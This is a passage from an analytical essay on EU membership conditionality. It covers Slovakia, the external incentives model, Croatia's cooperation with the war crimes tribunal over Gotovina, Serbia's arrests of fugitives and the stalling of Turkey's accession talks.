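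The EU made the two governments much the same offer. Reform threatened the way Mečiar governed, while Dzurinda's coalition wanted much of it anyway, so C was the main term in the inequality that changed. It changed because of an election. Haughton argues that Mečiar's opponents campaigned mainly to remove him and undo his illiberal rule, and that the EU's snub was one of several arguments they used. The language law was also partly a result of domestic politics, since a party of the Hungarian minority sat in the new coalition. The shared aim of joining the EU then helped hold the coalition's very different parties together in office.

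Even under Mečiar, the prospect of membership could change how individual deputies voted on a single law, although it did not change the prime minister's own position. Kelley describes how his government tried three times to amend the penal code so that the state could prosecute people for organising "subversive" rallies. The EU tied the issue to Slovakia's application. In February 1997, a few months before the Commission was due to assess the country, several members of the governing parties voted with the opposition and defeated the third attempt.

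### The re-test on new members and south-east Europe

In 2017 Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier revisited their model to see whether it held outside the setting they had built it for. They reviewed studies, including some of their own, of the new members after entry and of the candidates in the Western Balkans and Turkey.

| Setting | What the government could gain or lose | Did it believe the EU? | Cost at home | Compliance |
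|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe before entry | Membership | Yes | Moderate | Good |
| The same countries after entry, single market law | Court fines | Yes | Low | Good |
| The same countries after entry, democracy | Some rights of membership | Doubted the threat | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey before entry | Membership | Doubted the promise | High | Poor |

New members complied well with single market law after entry, which was a surprise because the model predicts that compliance will slip once a government has joined and has much less to lose. Between 2008 and 2015, most new members received fewer formal warnings from the Commission for breaking EU law than most old members did. Poland was the main exception. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call the overall record puzzling given the model. The worst failures on democracy, in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from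 2015, fit the model better.

In the Western Balkans and Turkey, average scores for political freedom improved until 2009, levelled off and then declined from 2013, while the quality of administration rose more steadily. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the loss of momentum mainly to the fading prospect of membership. Their table can't quite establish that, because in both settings with poor compliance the promise of membership had low credibility and the EU's demands were painful to meet. Changes within one country over time are better evidence. Macedonia, now North Macedonia, was among the keenest early reformers. Its efforts slowed after Greece blocked its accession talks over the country's name, and picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a settlement looked possible. Turkey also reformed while membership seemed likely and slid back later, although its domestic politics had changed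 by then as well. Candidates sometimes accepted even very painful demands, as Croatia did when the next step in its accession depended on them.

In the journal version, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) conceded that the model's conditions are highly abstract and must be specified for each context before anyone can test them properly. This is a real weakness, because a researcher can always explain compliance by saying the candidate must have believed the promise, and refusal by saying it must have had doubts. Kelley and the panel study largely avoid this problem because they infer the incentive from what European organisations did, not from how the candidate responded.

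### Would the reforms have come anyway?

The EU often made its firmest offers to countries that had already reformed the most. In 1997 its leaders chose the most democratic applicants for the first talks, so a simple correlation between offers and democracy partly reflects that choice. When Schimmelfennig and Scholtz left out every country that Freedom House already rated as free, the effect of a membership offer remained strong. This removes the most obvious form of selection bias, but a country can be eager to reform well before its rating improves.

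Haughton doubts that the prospect of membership changed much in the early 1990s. Leaders in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Estonia believed in free markets and wanted to copy the West, and he thinks the broad turn to democracy and capitalism would probably have happened without the EU. In Romania, where politicians were less interested in that model, the prospect of membership achieved little in the same years. Agarin and Yilmaz (2017) argue in *Talk the talk, or walk the walk?* that scholars generally overrated the EU's ability to enforce change from above and treated domestic politics mainly as an obstacle, seldom as a source of reform.

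The best evidence that the prospect of membership changed what candidates did is that they made changes they clearly did not want. Estonia had opened its economy almost completely, but had to introduce 10,794 new tariffs to match EU rules. Other candidates had to impose visa requirements on neighbours such as Ukraine. They probably would not have made these changes without the prospect of joining.

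Haughton also thinks the EU's influence was greatest while it was deciding whether to open talks, when the offer was credible and exclusion was still a real possibility. His example is Latvia, which the EU had passed over in 1997. In 1999 Latvia's parliament passed a law that regulated language use even in private businesses. Finland, which then held the EU presidency, warned that the law could keep Latvia from being invited to open talks. The Latvian president refused to sign it, and parliament passed a milder version days before the December summit. Estonia, which had already begun talks, made less impressive progress on minority policy that year.

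So in the countries that reformed first, the EU seems to have determined many specific laws, including some that most voters disliked, and to have made the reforms as a whole harder to reverse, though it probably did not cause the general direction of reform.

### Laws passed but not applied

Changing a law is easier than changing what officials, employers and police do. The clearest example is the treatment of the Roma. Candidates removed much of the formal discrimination against them, and the Commission raised the issue year after year, but prejudice and discrimination continued. Dzurinda's government was otherwise eager to please the EU, but its action on the Roma mostly amounted to declarations and resolutions. Haughton concludes that the EU was much better at changing the wording of policies than changing how they were applied. Commission officials told him privately that they struggled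 to keep up the pressure once a candidate had closed most of its chapters.

This criticism applies to Kelley's results too, since she measured legislation, and 14 good laws do not show that 14 groups of people were better off. She does report that minorities benefited from the new rights in education and language, but also that naturalisation in the Baltic states was progressing slowly, with problems in applying the law. None of the policy changes in her study had been reversed by early 2004, but the countries were still waiting to join, so they had good reason to keep the changes in place.

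Conditionality produced more than paper compliance. Several researchers have checked how new members apply EU directives in practice and did not find them generally worse at it than old members. Candidates that built specialised offices for EU law before joining also performed better afterwards. Courts and inspectors enforce single market rules, and businesses complain when a rival breaks them. A Roma family that a school turns away has much less help enforcing its rights. The EU's standards on minorities were also vaguer, and some existing members had poor records on protecting them.

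### Rewards without reform

The EU has sometimes rewarded candidates before they met its conditions. In December 1999 it invited Romania and Bulgaria to open accession talks, although the Commission had just reported that Romania lacked a functioning market economy and probably could not withstand competition in the single market. Haughton explains the invitation partly by geopolitics. Both countries had backed NATO's operation in Kosovo and lost money through the oil embargo on Serbia.

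The EU can also reward governments that are weakening democracy. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening membership talks with Macedonia while Nikola Gruevski's government was increasing its control over the state, as a wiretapping scandal revealed in 2015. Greece's veto over the country's name, not any judgement about its democracy, delayed the talks. *The interest of values*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), urges the EU to apply its conditions more consistently and predictably, and to take a more principled line with hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule.

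Each such decision gives other candidates a reason to think they might get in without reforming, which raises q. But rewards still had some connection to merit. When Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared the countries of south-east Europe, they found that those that had advanced furthest towards membership generally had better democracy scores. They think the EU had trouble there because candidates doubted its promise, not because it gave out rewards inconsistently.

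### Should some of the reforms wait until after entry?

The legal scholars Kochenov and Basheska (2025) question the whole method of setting conditions before accession. In *Ukraine and the EU Enlargement*, they argue that it can delay entry for years without producing lasting reform, and that it became a "haphazard exercise in window-dressing". The EU adopted it, they write, because it trusted the former communist countries less than it had trusted Greece, Portugal or Spain after their dictatorships.

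Kochenov and Basheska think the main flaw in the accession process is that member states habitually ignore the Commission's findings, as they did in the Western Balkans. They would therefore make the Council's unanimity rule easier to satisfy and keep bilateral disputes out of the process. Candidates would still have to respect democracy and the rule of law, but they could meet many other requirements during long transitional periods after joining, with much stronger enforcement by the EU. They point out that Britain entered quickly in the 1970s and adjusted afterwards.

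The external incentives model predicts little reform when the promise of membership is weak. The disappointing results in the Western Balkans fit that prediction, so they are not evidence that conditions fail when candidates believe the promise. Where the promise was firm, as in Estonia and Latvia, governments passed laws that years of argument had failed to secure. Conditionality can therefore work, but this is less help to a candidate today, because the member states that weakened the promise would have to make it firm.

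The two sides are closer than they look, because both blame the member states' unreliability, and Kochenov and Basheska would still make democracy and the rule of law conditions of entry. That is sensible given how little the EU could do about Hungary and Poland once they had joined. The new members' good record on single market law gives some support to Kochenov and Basheska's plan to leave other requirements until later. But those countries had done most of that work before they joined, when they could still be refused membership. Their record is weak evidence of how a country would behave if it joined first and did the work afterwards.

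## How did Croatia come to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal?

Most of the EU's political conditions are broad enough for a government to argue that it has already met them. Croatia had much less room to argue in 2005, when it had to help put General Ante Gotovina, whom many Croats regarded as a war hero, on trial abroad before it could start accession talks.

The United Nations Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in The Hague in 1993, during the wars that broke up Yugoslavia, to try those responsible for the worst crimes (UN News, *UN war crimes tribunal overturns convictions of two former Croatian generals*, 2012). Every state had a legal duty to help. But the tribunal had no police and could not try people in their absence, so it relied on governments to hand over suspects, including some who had fought for them. In 2005, chief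 prosecutor Carla Del Ponte told the Security Council that pressure from the EU and the United States did more than anything else to make these governments comply (*Address by Carla Del Ponte, Prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal*).

### Why Gotovina was a costly suspect

In the summer of 1995, Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, the offensive in which Croatia retook the Krajina region from rebel Serbs. The Croatian state celebrates it as the country's liberation, while Croatian Serbs remember a mass expulsion, according to Pavlakovic's *From a Stormy Past to a Troubled Future*. The tribunal indicted Gotovina in June 2001, and he disappeared. The charges listed in OSCE's *Reaction in Croatia to the arrest of Ante Gotovina* (2005) included the murder of at least 150 Serbs and the destruction of thousands of homes. Prosecutors also accused Croatia's late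 wartime president of taking part in a criminal plan to drive the Serbs out permanently, so many Croats felt that the whole country was on trial.

Politicians knew that arresting Gotovina would be unpopular. In January 2005 the deputy prime minister, Jadranka Kosor, said that if she came across him she would not report him because she "would not recognize him", according to Human Rights Watch. After his arrest, over 53% of Croats in newspaper polls thought it was bad for the country and only 23% thought it was good. About 50,000 people attended a rally for him in Split. Still, OSCE observers found little unrest and a sense of relief among politicians, so the political damage may have been smaller than the government had feared. It also helped that Spanish police made the arrest, so Croatian officers didn't have to.

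### From the postponement to the arrest

In June 2004 Del Ponte told diplomats in Zagreb that Croatia was cooperating fully, but that she would withdraw this assessment if the government's efforts slackened, according to a leaked cable (US Embassy Zagreb, 2004). EU leaders made Croatia a candidate that month. In December they agreed to open talks on 17 March 2005, provided that Croatia was cooperating fully. By March Del Ponte no longer thought it was. On 16 March the foreign ministers postponed the talks, which the EU had never done before, according to Mahony, in *Onderhandelingen met Kroatië over toetreding tot EU uitgesteld*.

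The EU was divided over the decision. Another leaked cable, US Embassy Brussels' *What Next on Croatia's EU Accession Negotiations* (2005), reported that Britain, Germany, France and Italy were among the majority that favoured postponement, while Austria, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary had long been ready to start. Opening talks required unanimity, so the disagreement was enough to postpone them, as the EU had threatened. The ministers also disagreed about what "full cooperation" meant. Most felt that they could not leave the judgement to the tribunal, but even Britain and the Netherlands would not say that full cooperation required Gotovina's presence in The Hague.

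In June 2005 Del Ponte told the Security Council that cooperation meant either delivering Gotovina or giving her usable intelligence on where he was. By then Croatia had agreed an operational plan with her office and begun to carry it out. Her later report, ICTY's *Assessment by the Prosecutor of the Co-operation Provided by Croatia* (2005), describes how Croatian intelligence services leaked information and withheld evidence in the first half of the year but improved markedly from May. Croatian agencies sent her over 130 reports on the search for Gotovina during 2005.

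On 3 October 2005 Carla Del Ponte, the tribunal's chief prosecutor, reported that Croatia had been cooperating fully "for a few weeks now". EU ministers accepted her assessment the same day, and accession talks opened within hours. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Croatia* (2005) added that full cooperation would remain a requirement throughout the talks, so Croatia could not safely stop searching for the fugitive general Ante Gotovina. Spanish police arrested him in Tenerife on 7 December.

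### Was the prosecutor's verdict political?

Many people thought at the time that political pressure had influenced Del Ponte's favourable report on Croatia. On 30 September, three days before the report, she had said in Zagreb, "You cannot imagine how disappointed I am," according to The Irish Times' *Setback to Croatia's EU talks*. The ministers about to decide on Croatia were also struggling to agree on opening talks with Turkey, which Austria, Croatia's keenest supporter, was resisting. Liberal members of the European Parliament asked what had suddenly changed, according to Agence Europe's *Reassured by Carla del Ponte's report and agreement with Turkey*. Del Ponte denied that pressure could change her views, The Irish Times' *EU talks beckon as UN hails Croatian cooperation* reported.

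After the arrest, Del Ponte said that Croatia had given her indisputable evidence on 29 September, the day before her gloomy remarks, that Gotovina was in Spain. She said that she and a small circle of officials had kept it secret so that he would not flee. If her account is accurate, Croatia had met the test she set in June, and her public disappointment may have been partly a cover. Her written assessment of 3 October even cited sources who placed him in Croatia or Bosnia.

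The arrest in Spain fits this account, although Del Ponte had an obvious interest in defending her decision. She also had good reason not to certify Croatia too early, because EU pressure was her main means of getting Gotovina arrested. Governments may well have pressed her, but her assessment seems to have been right by a standard she had announced months before.

But because of the secrecy, other governments in the region saw only that the EU had opened talks while Gotovina was still free, so the EU appeared to have backed down.

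### Why the condition worked

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite the case as evidence for their external incentives model, arguing that a government may accept serious political damage for a reward that is near and important. Croatia could open accession talks within months, although membership was still eight years away. But the government had known since December 2004 that talks depended on cooperation, and its intelligence services improved only after the EU postponed the talks. The postponement seems to have mattered at least as much as the offer of talks.

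It also helped that someone outside the member governments, the tribunal's chief prosecutor Carla Del Ponte, assessed Croatia's compliance. The governments disagreed about what would be enough, so Croatia could otherwise have spent the summer lobbying the friendlier ones for an easier test. Del Ponte could tell Croatia what was missing, and her office worked with Croatian investigators almost daily. The governments still made the final decision, but refusing talks would have been awkward after she had certified compliance.

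Del Ponte credited the EU's incentives and the joint operational plan. She also thanked the United States for insisting that Croatia could not join NATO while Gotovina was at large. That makes it hard to say how much the EU achieved alone.

### Documents that may never have existed

The next dispute was over the artillery records from Operation Storm, including maps, logbooks and lists of targets, which prosecutors wanted for Gotovina's trial. They asked for them in 2007, and in September 2008 the judges told Croatia to search harder. Croatia filed 18 reports on its efforts. An officer told investigators that one map had been burned, and the last known holder of another had died. Croatia said that many of the other documents had never existed. Serge Brammertz, Del Ponte's successor, told the Security Council in December 2009 that Croatia was falling short of its obligations, the news service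 IWPR reported.

By the end of 2008 Croatia had met every benchmark for opening chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights. None of the benchmarks mentioned the tribunal, but five member states blocked the chapter over the documents, according to the Croatian news site tportal. In a November 2009 cable, published by Scoop, a US embassy suggested making cooperation a condition for closing the chapter instead. Kosor, by then prime minister, had just told an American envoy about her government's efforts to satisfy the tribunal. In June 2010 the ministers let the chapter open with the documents still missing, and full cooperation became a benchmark for closing it.

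A month later the judges refused to order Croatia to hand over the documents. In ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010), they found they could not be sure whether the documents had been created, still existed or were within Croatia's reach. They acknowledged Croatia's "substantial efforts" but left many questions open. Brammertz still described the documents as unaccounted for in June 2011. The EU did not delay Croatia's accession over them, and Croatia joined on 1 July 2013.

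Croatia had to show "full cooperation" with the tribunal both in 2005 and after 2008, under much the same wording. In 2005 the test was clear because anyone could check whether Gotovina was in custody in The Hague. After 2008 it depended on whether Croatia was hiding a map that might never have existed. Croatia couldn't prove that it wasn't, and nobody else could check, so any suspicious member state could prolong the uncertainty.

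### The acquittal

In April 2011 the tribunal sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison. The trial judges had treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as evidence of unlawful attacks on towns. All five appeal judges rejected that reasoning, and on 16 November 2012 they overturned his convictions by three votes to two, according to ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Acquits and Orders Release of Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012). One dissenting judge complained of the "sheer volume of errors" in the majority's reasoning.

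The EU had required Croatia to help bring a suspect to trial, and a fair trial can end in acquittal, so the result does not make the condition a mistake. But it shows that an outside body can judge well whether a government is cooperating and still be bitterly divided over the case itself.

### Serbia's slower and patchier cooperation

Serbia faced the same condition but had many more suspects within reach. The most wanted were Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, the political and military leaders of the Bosnian Serbs. Serbian officials admitted that the army had protected Mladić until at least May 2002. Pawelec and Grimm's *Does National Identity Matter?* compares Serbia's arrests and transfers from 2000 to 2011 with what the EU and the United States were offering at the time.

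| Date | What was at stake | What Serbia did |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2001 | $100 million in US aid, with a deadline of 31 March | Arrested former president Slobodan Milošević on 1 April |
| June 2001 | US support at an aid conference | Handed Milošević over the day before |
| January 2005 | A Commission decision on whether association talks could start | Announced a general's "voluntary" surrender |
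| Late 2005 | Little, since the EU opened those talks with Mladić still free | Stopped cooperating |
| Mid-2007 | Resumption of the talks, which the EU had suspended | Helped to arrest two suspects |
| Mid-2008 | Benefits of a signed association agreement | Arrested Karadžić |
| 2009–2010 | Little, since the EU granted visa-free travel with Mladić still free | Made no arrests |
| May–July 2011 | Candidate status | Arrested Mladić and the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić |

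Serbia mostly cooperated when a particular reward was close and stopped when it could advance without cooperating. The EU relaxed its demands several times, partly to help pro-European parties win elections and partly to calm Serbia over Kosovo. Pawelec and Grimm also say that the opening of Croatia's talks in October 2005 damaged the EU's credibility in Serbia. If Del Ponte's account is right, the EU had kept to its condition, but Serbia could not have known that.

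Domestic politics mattered as well. Nationalists held powerful posts in Belgrade until the 2008 election, and the new government arrested Karadžić within weeks of taking office. It then left Mladić free for almost three more years, so the change of government was not enough to bring full cooperation.

### Can national identity block a condition?

Freyburg and Richter argued in *National Identity Matters* (2010) that if a demand contradicts how a nation sees itself, its government will regard compliance as inappropriate and refuse or comply only in part, whatever the reward. Their example was Croatia's prosecution of war crimes, where they thought the EU had only partly succeeded.

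Pawelec and Grimm tested the identity explanation on Serbia. If identity were the obstacle, Serbs should have come to trust the tribunal, or to want a reckoning with the past, before their government complied. Polls showed neither. In 2009, 64% opposed handing over Mladić. Around the time of his arrest in 2011, 40% still called him a national hero and 78% would not have helped anyone find him. The president justified the arrest as a step towards joining the EU and made no moral argument for it. Pawelec and Grimm concluded that identity may help explain the delays but cannot explain why Serbia eventually complied.

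This is strong evidence that some incentives can overcome national identity. Their explanation that small, prompt rewards triggered the arrests is less secure, because the EU and the United States set so many deadlines that an arrest would often fall near one by chance. The pauses after the EU gave rewards away are more persuasive. National identity probably hinders cooperation mainly because politicians fear voters who admire the suspect, and a large enough reward can outweigh that fear.

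The two studies also looked at different tasks. A few officials can track down a fugitive in secret, as happened in Croatia. Fair trials at home require police, prosecutors, judges and witnesses across the country to act against their own side for years, and the EU can't easily tie that to a single deadline. Identity could be a much greater obstacle to fair trials than to finding a fugitive.

### What the pressure did not change

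On the day the arrest became public, Prime Minister Ivo Sanader told parliament that the war had been "defensive, just, legitimate and liberating". He promised that the state would help establish the truth about the accused generals. The government cooperated without asking voters to change their views of the war, which probably made cooperation easier and left those views largely unchanged.

Croatia's own war crimes trials lagged behind its cooperation with the tribunal. In September 2005 the tribunal trusted Croatia enough to transfer a case against two Croatian officers to its courts. But that December Amnesty International found that Croatian courts had produced only a handful of convictions for crimes against Croatian Serbs, and that impunity was widespread.

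The acquittal seemed to confirm what most Croats already believed. Radonić's *The Acquittal of the Croatian Generals Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* reports that 96% of Croats welcomed the verdict and 100,000 people greeted the two generals in Zagreb, while Serbia reacted with outrage. Much of Croatia's leadership and media took the verdict as clearing the whole operation. The president and prime minister did say that crimes by individuals still needed prosecuting, but Croatia was then less than eight months from joining the EU, and the threat of keeping it out had lost most of its force.

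## Why did Turkey's accession talks stall?

Croatia and Turkey opened accession talks on the same day, 3 October 2005. Croatia joined the EU less than eight years later, while Turkey has provisionally closed only one of 35 negotiating chapters, in June 2006. Turkey has been a candidate since 1999, longer than any other current candidate, and neither side has called off the talks.

### From association to candidate status

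Turkey's 1963 association agreement with the European Economic Community mentioned membership as a later possibility, and Turkey applied to join in 1987. Two years later the Commission advised against opening talks. A customs union, mainly for industrial goods, followed in 1995, but in December 1997 EU leaders left Turkey off their list of 11 candidates. They reversed that decision in December 1999.

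Major reforms began within two years. In October 2001 the Turkish parliament made 34 amendments to the constitution. In August 2002 it abolished the death penalty in peacetime and allowed broadcasting and private lessons in Kurdish. Abolition spared Abdullah Öcalan, the widely hated leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK, whom a court had sentenced to death in 1999. The nationalist party in the governing coalition voted against abolition. Parliament removed the death penalty from the constitution altogether in 2004.

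In December 2002 EU leaders promised to decide two years later whether Turkey was ready for talks. *Turkey and the European Union in 2005* (2006) describes even this limited timetable as quite important in speeding up reform. The laws that followed dealt with more sensitive subjects, including minorities' cultural rights and the army's hold over elected governments. In 2003, for example, parliament cut the powers of the National Security Council, which generals had long used to steer ministers. EU leaders concluded in December 2004 that Turkey met the political criteria "sufficiently", and set a date for talks.

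The EU offered Turkey grudging terms for the talks. France wanted the negotiating framework to call them "open-ended", and Austria wanted it to mention a "privileged partnership" short of membership, European Voice reported in September 2005. Austria backed down after 30 hours of argument that ended on the day the talks were due to begin, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Turkish Delight*. The final text named accession as the shared objective but did not guarantee it, and ruled out entry before 2014. Chatham House called this "constructive ambiguity", intended partly to calm the European public. The EU has used similar wording for other candidates, so it may not have meant much. The possibility of permanent limits on Turks' right to work in western Europe, which PBS reported in 2004, was a stronger sign of reluctance.

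### Cyprus and the frozen chapters

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded and occupied the north. Turkey is the only country that recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, and it does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, which governs the south. In April 2004 both communities voted on a United Nations plan to reunite the island. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots supported it and 76% of Greek Cypriots rejected it. The Republic of Cyprus joined the EU a week later anyway, which gave it a veto over Turkey's accession. According to *The EU and Türkiye*, a mid-2026 paper from the Centre for European Reform think tank, Turkey had once seen the EU as a possible mediator but has regarded it as one-sided since Cyprus joined.

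Turkey now had to extend its customs union to Cyprus. It signed a protocol to do so in July 2005, but declared that signing did not mean it recognized the Republic of Cyprus, and kept its ports and airports closed to Cypriot ships and planes. A motion in the European Parliament (2005) called for the EU not to open talks without a clear Turkish commitment to carry out the protocol, but the EU went ahead. Turkey wanted the EU to end the economic isolation of northern Cyprus first, as EU ministers had promised after the referendum. The Republic of Cyprus objected to the main measure, direct trade with the north, and the Council never adopted it.

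In December 2006 the Council froze eight chapters connected with the customs union. It also decided that Turkey could not close any chapter until it carried out the protocol, which it still has not done. That is why Turkey has closed only the science chapter, which it did six months before the decision.

Individual members then added their own blocks. France, under President Nicolas Sarkozy, blocked five chapters in 2007, including one the Council had already frozen, because they led too directly to membership. Cyprus announced in 2009 that it would block six more. France later lifted three of its blocks, and Turkey opened its sixteenth and latest chapter in June 2016.

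| What happened | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey opened and provisionally closed it | 1 | Science and research |
| Turkey opened them but could not close them | 15 | Taxation, environment |
| The Council froze them in 2006 | 8 | Transport, agriculture |
| Cyprus blocked them in 2009 | 6 | Judiciary and fundamental rights, energy |
| France blocked it in 2007 | 1 | Institutions |
| Turkey did not meet the tests for opening them | 3 | Public procurement, competition, social policy |
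| The EU leaves it until the end | 1 | "Other issues" |

EU members blocked 15 negotiating chapters, and three more remained unopened because Turkey had not met the conditions. The blocked chapters include the two on courts, policing and fundamental rights, so the EU never gave Turkey formal benchmarks for its judiciary. When the Turkish government later took control of the courts, the EU had no negotiations on the judiciary where it could object.

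### The migration deal and the standstill

In 2015 more than 850,000 people reached Greece by sea, nearly all of them from Turkey. On 18 March 2016 Turkey agreed to take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands, and the EU agreed to resettle one Syrian from Turkey for each Syrian returned. The EU also promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey and agreed to open another chapter of the accession talks. It offered visa-free travel by the end of June if Turkey met 72 requirements. The EU opened the chapter, which covered its budget, that June in return for Turkey's border control rather than for political reforms.

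In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that concentrated power in the presidency.

On 26 June 2018, EU ministers stated in *Enlargement and Stabilisation and Association Process* that the talks had "effectively come to a standstill". They would not consider opening or closing more chapters, or work on modernising the customs union. Bianet reported that they also condemned the detention of journalists, academics and members of parliament. The Turkish foreign ministry accused them of hypocrisy. On the same day, the ministers praised Turkey's "constructive cooperation" on migration, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey's EU accession talks at 'standstill'* (2018).

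### Four explanations and the timing of reform

One explanation is that the EU's promise of membership lost credibility because powerful members opposed Turkish entry whatever Turkey did. Two others concern the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won power in November 2002. The party may have lost interest in joining once it no longer needed the EU's protection from the army and courts, or it may have turned against reforms that had begun to threaten its power. A fourth explanation is that Turkey's size and religion, together with the Cyprus dispute, made admission unlikely from the start.

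These explanations make different predictions about when reform should have sped up and slowed down.

| Period | What the EU was offering | The government's position at home | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | Candidate status, no date for talks | A three-party coalition that included nationalists | Constitutional changes, end of the death penalty in peacetime |
| 2002–2005 | A decision on talks by a fixed date | AKP majority, with the army and senior judges hostile | Fastest |
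| 2005–2010 | Talks, with more and more chapters blocked | AKP re-elected, but still under threat from the courts | Slower and selective |
| 2010–2016 | One new chapter in five years, then two after the refugee crisis began | AKP in control of the army and increasingly of the courts | Reversals |
| Since 2016 | No realistic prospect of entry | A president with few checks on his power | Severe decline |

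### Did the EU's promise stop being believable?

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of the EU losing influence as its promise of membership became less credible. In EU surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55% to 59% of respondents opposed Turkish membership, and a majority opposed it even if Turkey met every condition. Austria and France announced that they would hold referendums on Turkish entry. France changed its constitution to require a referendum on every new member after Croatia, unless more than 60% of parliament approved the entry. Turkey's membership could therefore depend on a French vote ten years away that the Turkish government could not influence.

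When Turkey's accession talks opened, its democracy scores were better than those of every Western Balkan country except Croatia. The EU later blocked Turkey's negotiating chapters while still assuring weaker performers that they would join once they were ready.

In the German Marshall Fund's annual surveys, the share of Turks who called EU membership a good thing fell from 73% in 2004 to 38% in 2010. In the late 2000s, only about a quarter expected Turkey to get in. This loss of faith came before the worst reversals, which is consistent with lost credibility having helped to cause them. But Turks may also have become pessimistic because their own government had stopped reforming.

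Reform slowed in 2005, before the Council had frozen any part of the talks, which counts against this explanation. Doubts about accession may have started before the freeze, though. French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed EU constitution that spring, which the Elcano paper says hardened the mood against Turkey. The EU's timetable may also have caused the slowdown. Until December 2004, Turkey was working towards a decision with a fixed date, much as Croatia was before its own talks. After that decision, the next big reward was at least a decade away.

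### Did the governing party stop needing the EU?

The AKP grew out of Islamist parties that Turkish courts had banned, and in 1997 the army had forced an Islamist prime minister from office. The new government therefore badly wanted the generals out of politics, as the EU demanded. Oxford Analytica's *GREECE/TURKEY*, a 2005 briefing, credited Erdoğan's government with "great strides" over the previous two years.

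The army and courts remained a danger to the AKP for some time. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of banning the party. In 2010 voters approved constitutional changes to how senior judges were chosen, and by 2011 the government had the upper hand over the generals as well. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier date the main reversal of EU-inspired reforms from 2010, just as the party's need for outside protection was ending. They find that between 2005 and 2010 reform continued mainly where it suited the government.

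But an earlier government had begun the reforms. The coalition that abolished the peacetime death penalty included nationalists who hated the idea, and it did not need the EU's help against the army. The offer of candidate status must have prompted some of the reform by itself, most likely because membership was so popular with voters.

A party that no longer needs the EU might lose interest in further reform, but it would have no reason to undo what it had already passed unless those reforms had become a nuisance. In December 2013 independent prosecutors became a threat to the people in power when they opened corruption cases that reached the families of several ministers. The government called the cases a plot, transferred thousands of police officers, and gave the justice minister more control over the body that appoints judges. Turkey's score in Transparency International's corruption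 index, where 100 is cleanest, fell from 50 in 2013 to 31 in 2025.

The offer of visa-free travel in 2016 shows how politically difficult reform had become. Visa-free travel would have pleased millions of voters and was only three months away. Turkey met all but a few of the requirements, but it refused to narrow its anti-terrorism law, which prosecutors had used against journalists and academics. The government argued that it could not do so during a wave of bombings. It may also have doubted that member states would let 80 million people travel freely, so a lack of trust may have contributed to the refusal. Still, the offer failed even though a similarly large and prompt reward had persuaded Croatia to cooperate in the Gotovina case.

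Nobody blocked three of the chapters, and Turkey could have opened them at any time before 2018. It may have seen little point, given how many others it could not open, but the reforms would also have been painful for the government, because rules on public procurement and state aid limit its ability to favour friendly companies. The Centre for European Reform notes that the Commission was still complaining in 2025 that Turkish authorities negotiated too many contracts directly with chosen bidders and disclosed too little about state aid.

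### Was the answer always going to be no?

Opponents of Turkish entry were already arguing in 2004 that the country was too big, too poor and too culturally different. Its population was larger than that of almost any member, so it would have had one of the biggest votes in the Council. Much of the resistance was cultural, and several centre-right parties opposed entry on principle, an objection that no reform could have answered.

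Turkey's size and religion probably mattered because they affected whether Turks believed the EU would admit them. Neither changed, so they cannot by themselves explain why Turkey reformed quickly in 2002 and slid back after 2010. Before 2005, a Turkish government could hope that reluctant member states would eventually change their minds, as they had in 1999. After that, French and Austrian leaders told it openly that they might not.

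The Cyprus dispute was a less inevitable obstacle. It blocked Turkey's talks because EU leaders decided in 1999 that the island could join without a settlement, then admitted it a week after Greek Cypriots voted against one. Had the EU required a settlement first, the Greek Cypriot government would have had a strong reason to support one, and Turkey would have faced one fewer veto.

The EU's promise of membership probably weakened first, between 2005 and 2009, which removed much of the AKP's reason to reform. The party was also coming to need the reforms less and fear them more. In the compliance inequality, the chance of admission fell while the political risk of reform rose. We can't tell whether a firm promise would have kept Erdoğan reforming, since other elected leaders have dismantled checks on their power while their countries were EU members.

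The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Türkiye* (2026), a resolution passed in June, attributes the standstill to the decline of democracy and the rule of law in Turkey and to tense bilateral relations. That is a fair account of the 2018 decision, but member states had blocked about half of the chapters years before the worst of that decline.

### Why has neither side ended the talks?

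The 2005 framework allows the Council to suspend the talks by qualified majority if Turkey seriously and persistently breaches the EU's basic principles. The Council has never used this power, but its 2018 conclusions halted the talks in practice while leaving Turkey a candidate.

The most immediate benefit for the EU is cooperation on migration. Turkey was recently hosting 2.7 million refugees, mostly Syrians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye rejects EU commission report as 'biased' and counterproductive*. The EU has spent close to €12.5 billion since 2011 on them and their host communities. Enlargement commissioner Marta Kos told the European Parliament that the 2016 deal was still working and that irregular arrivals from Turkey had fallen by a third in a year, according to commonspace.eu's *Turkey's accession to the European Union frozen due to lack of progress*. Turkey also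 has NATO's second-largest army, which has become more valuable to Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

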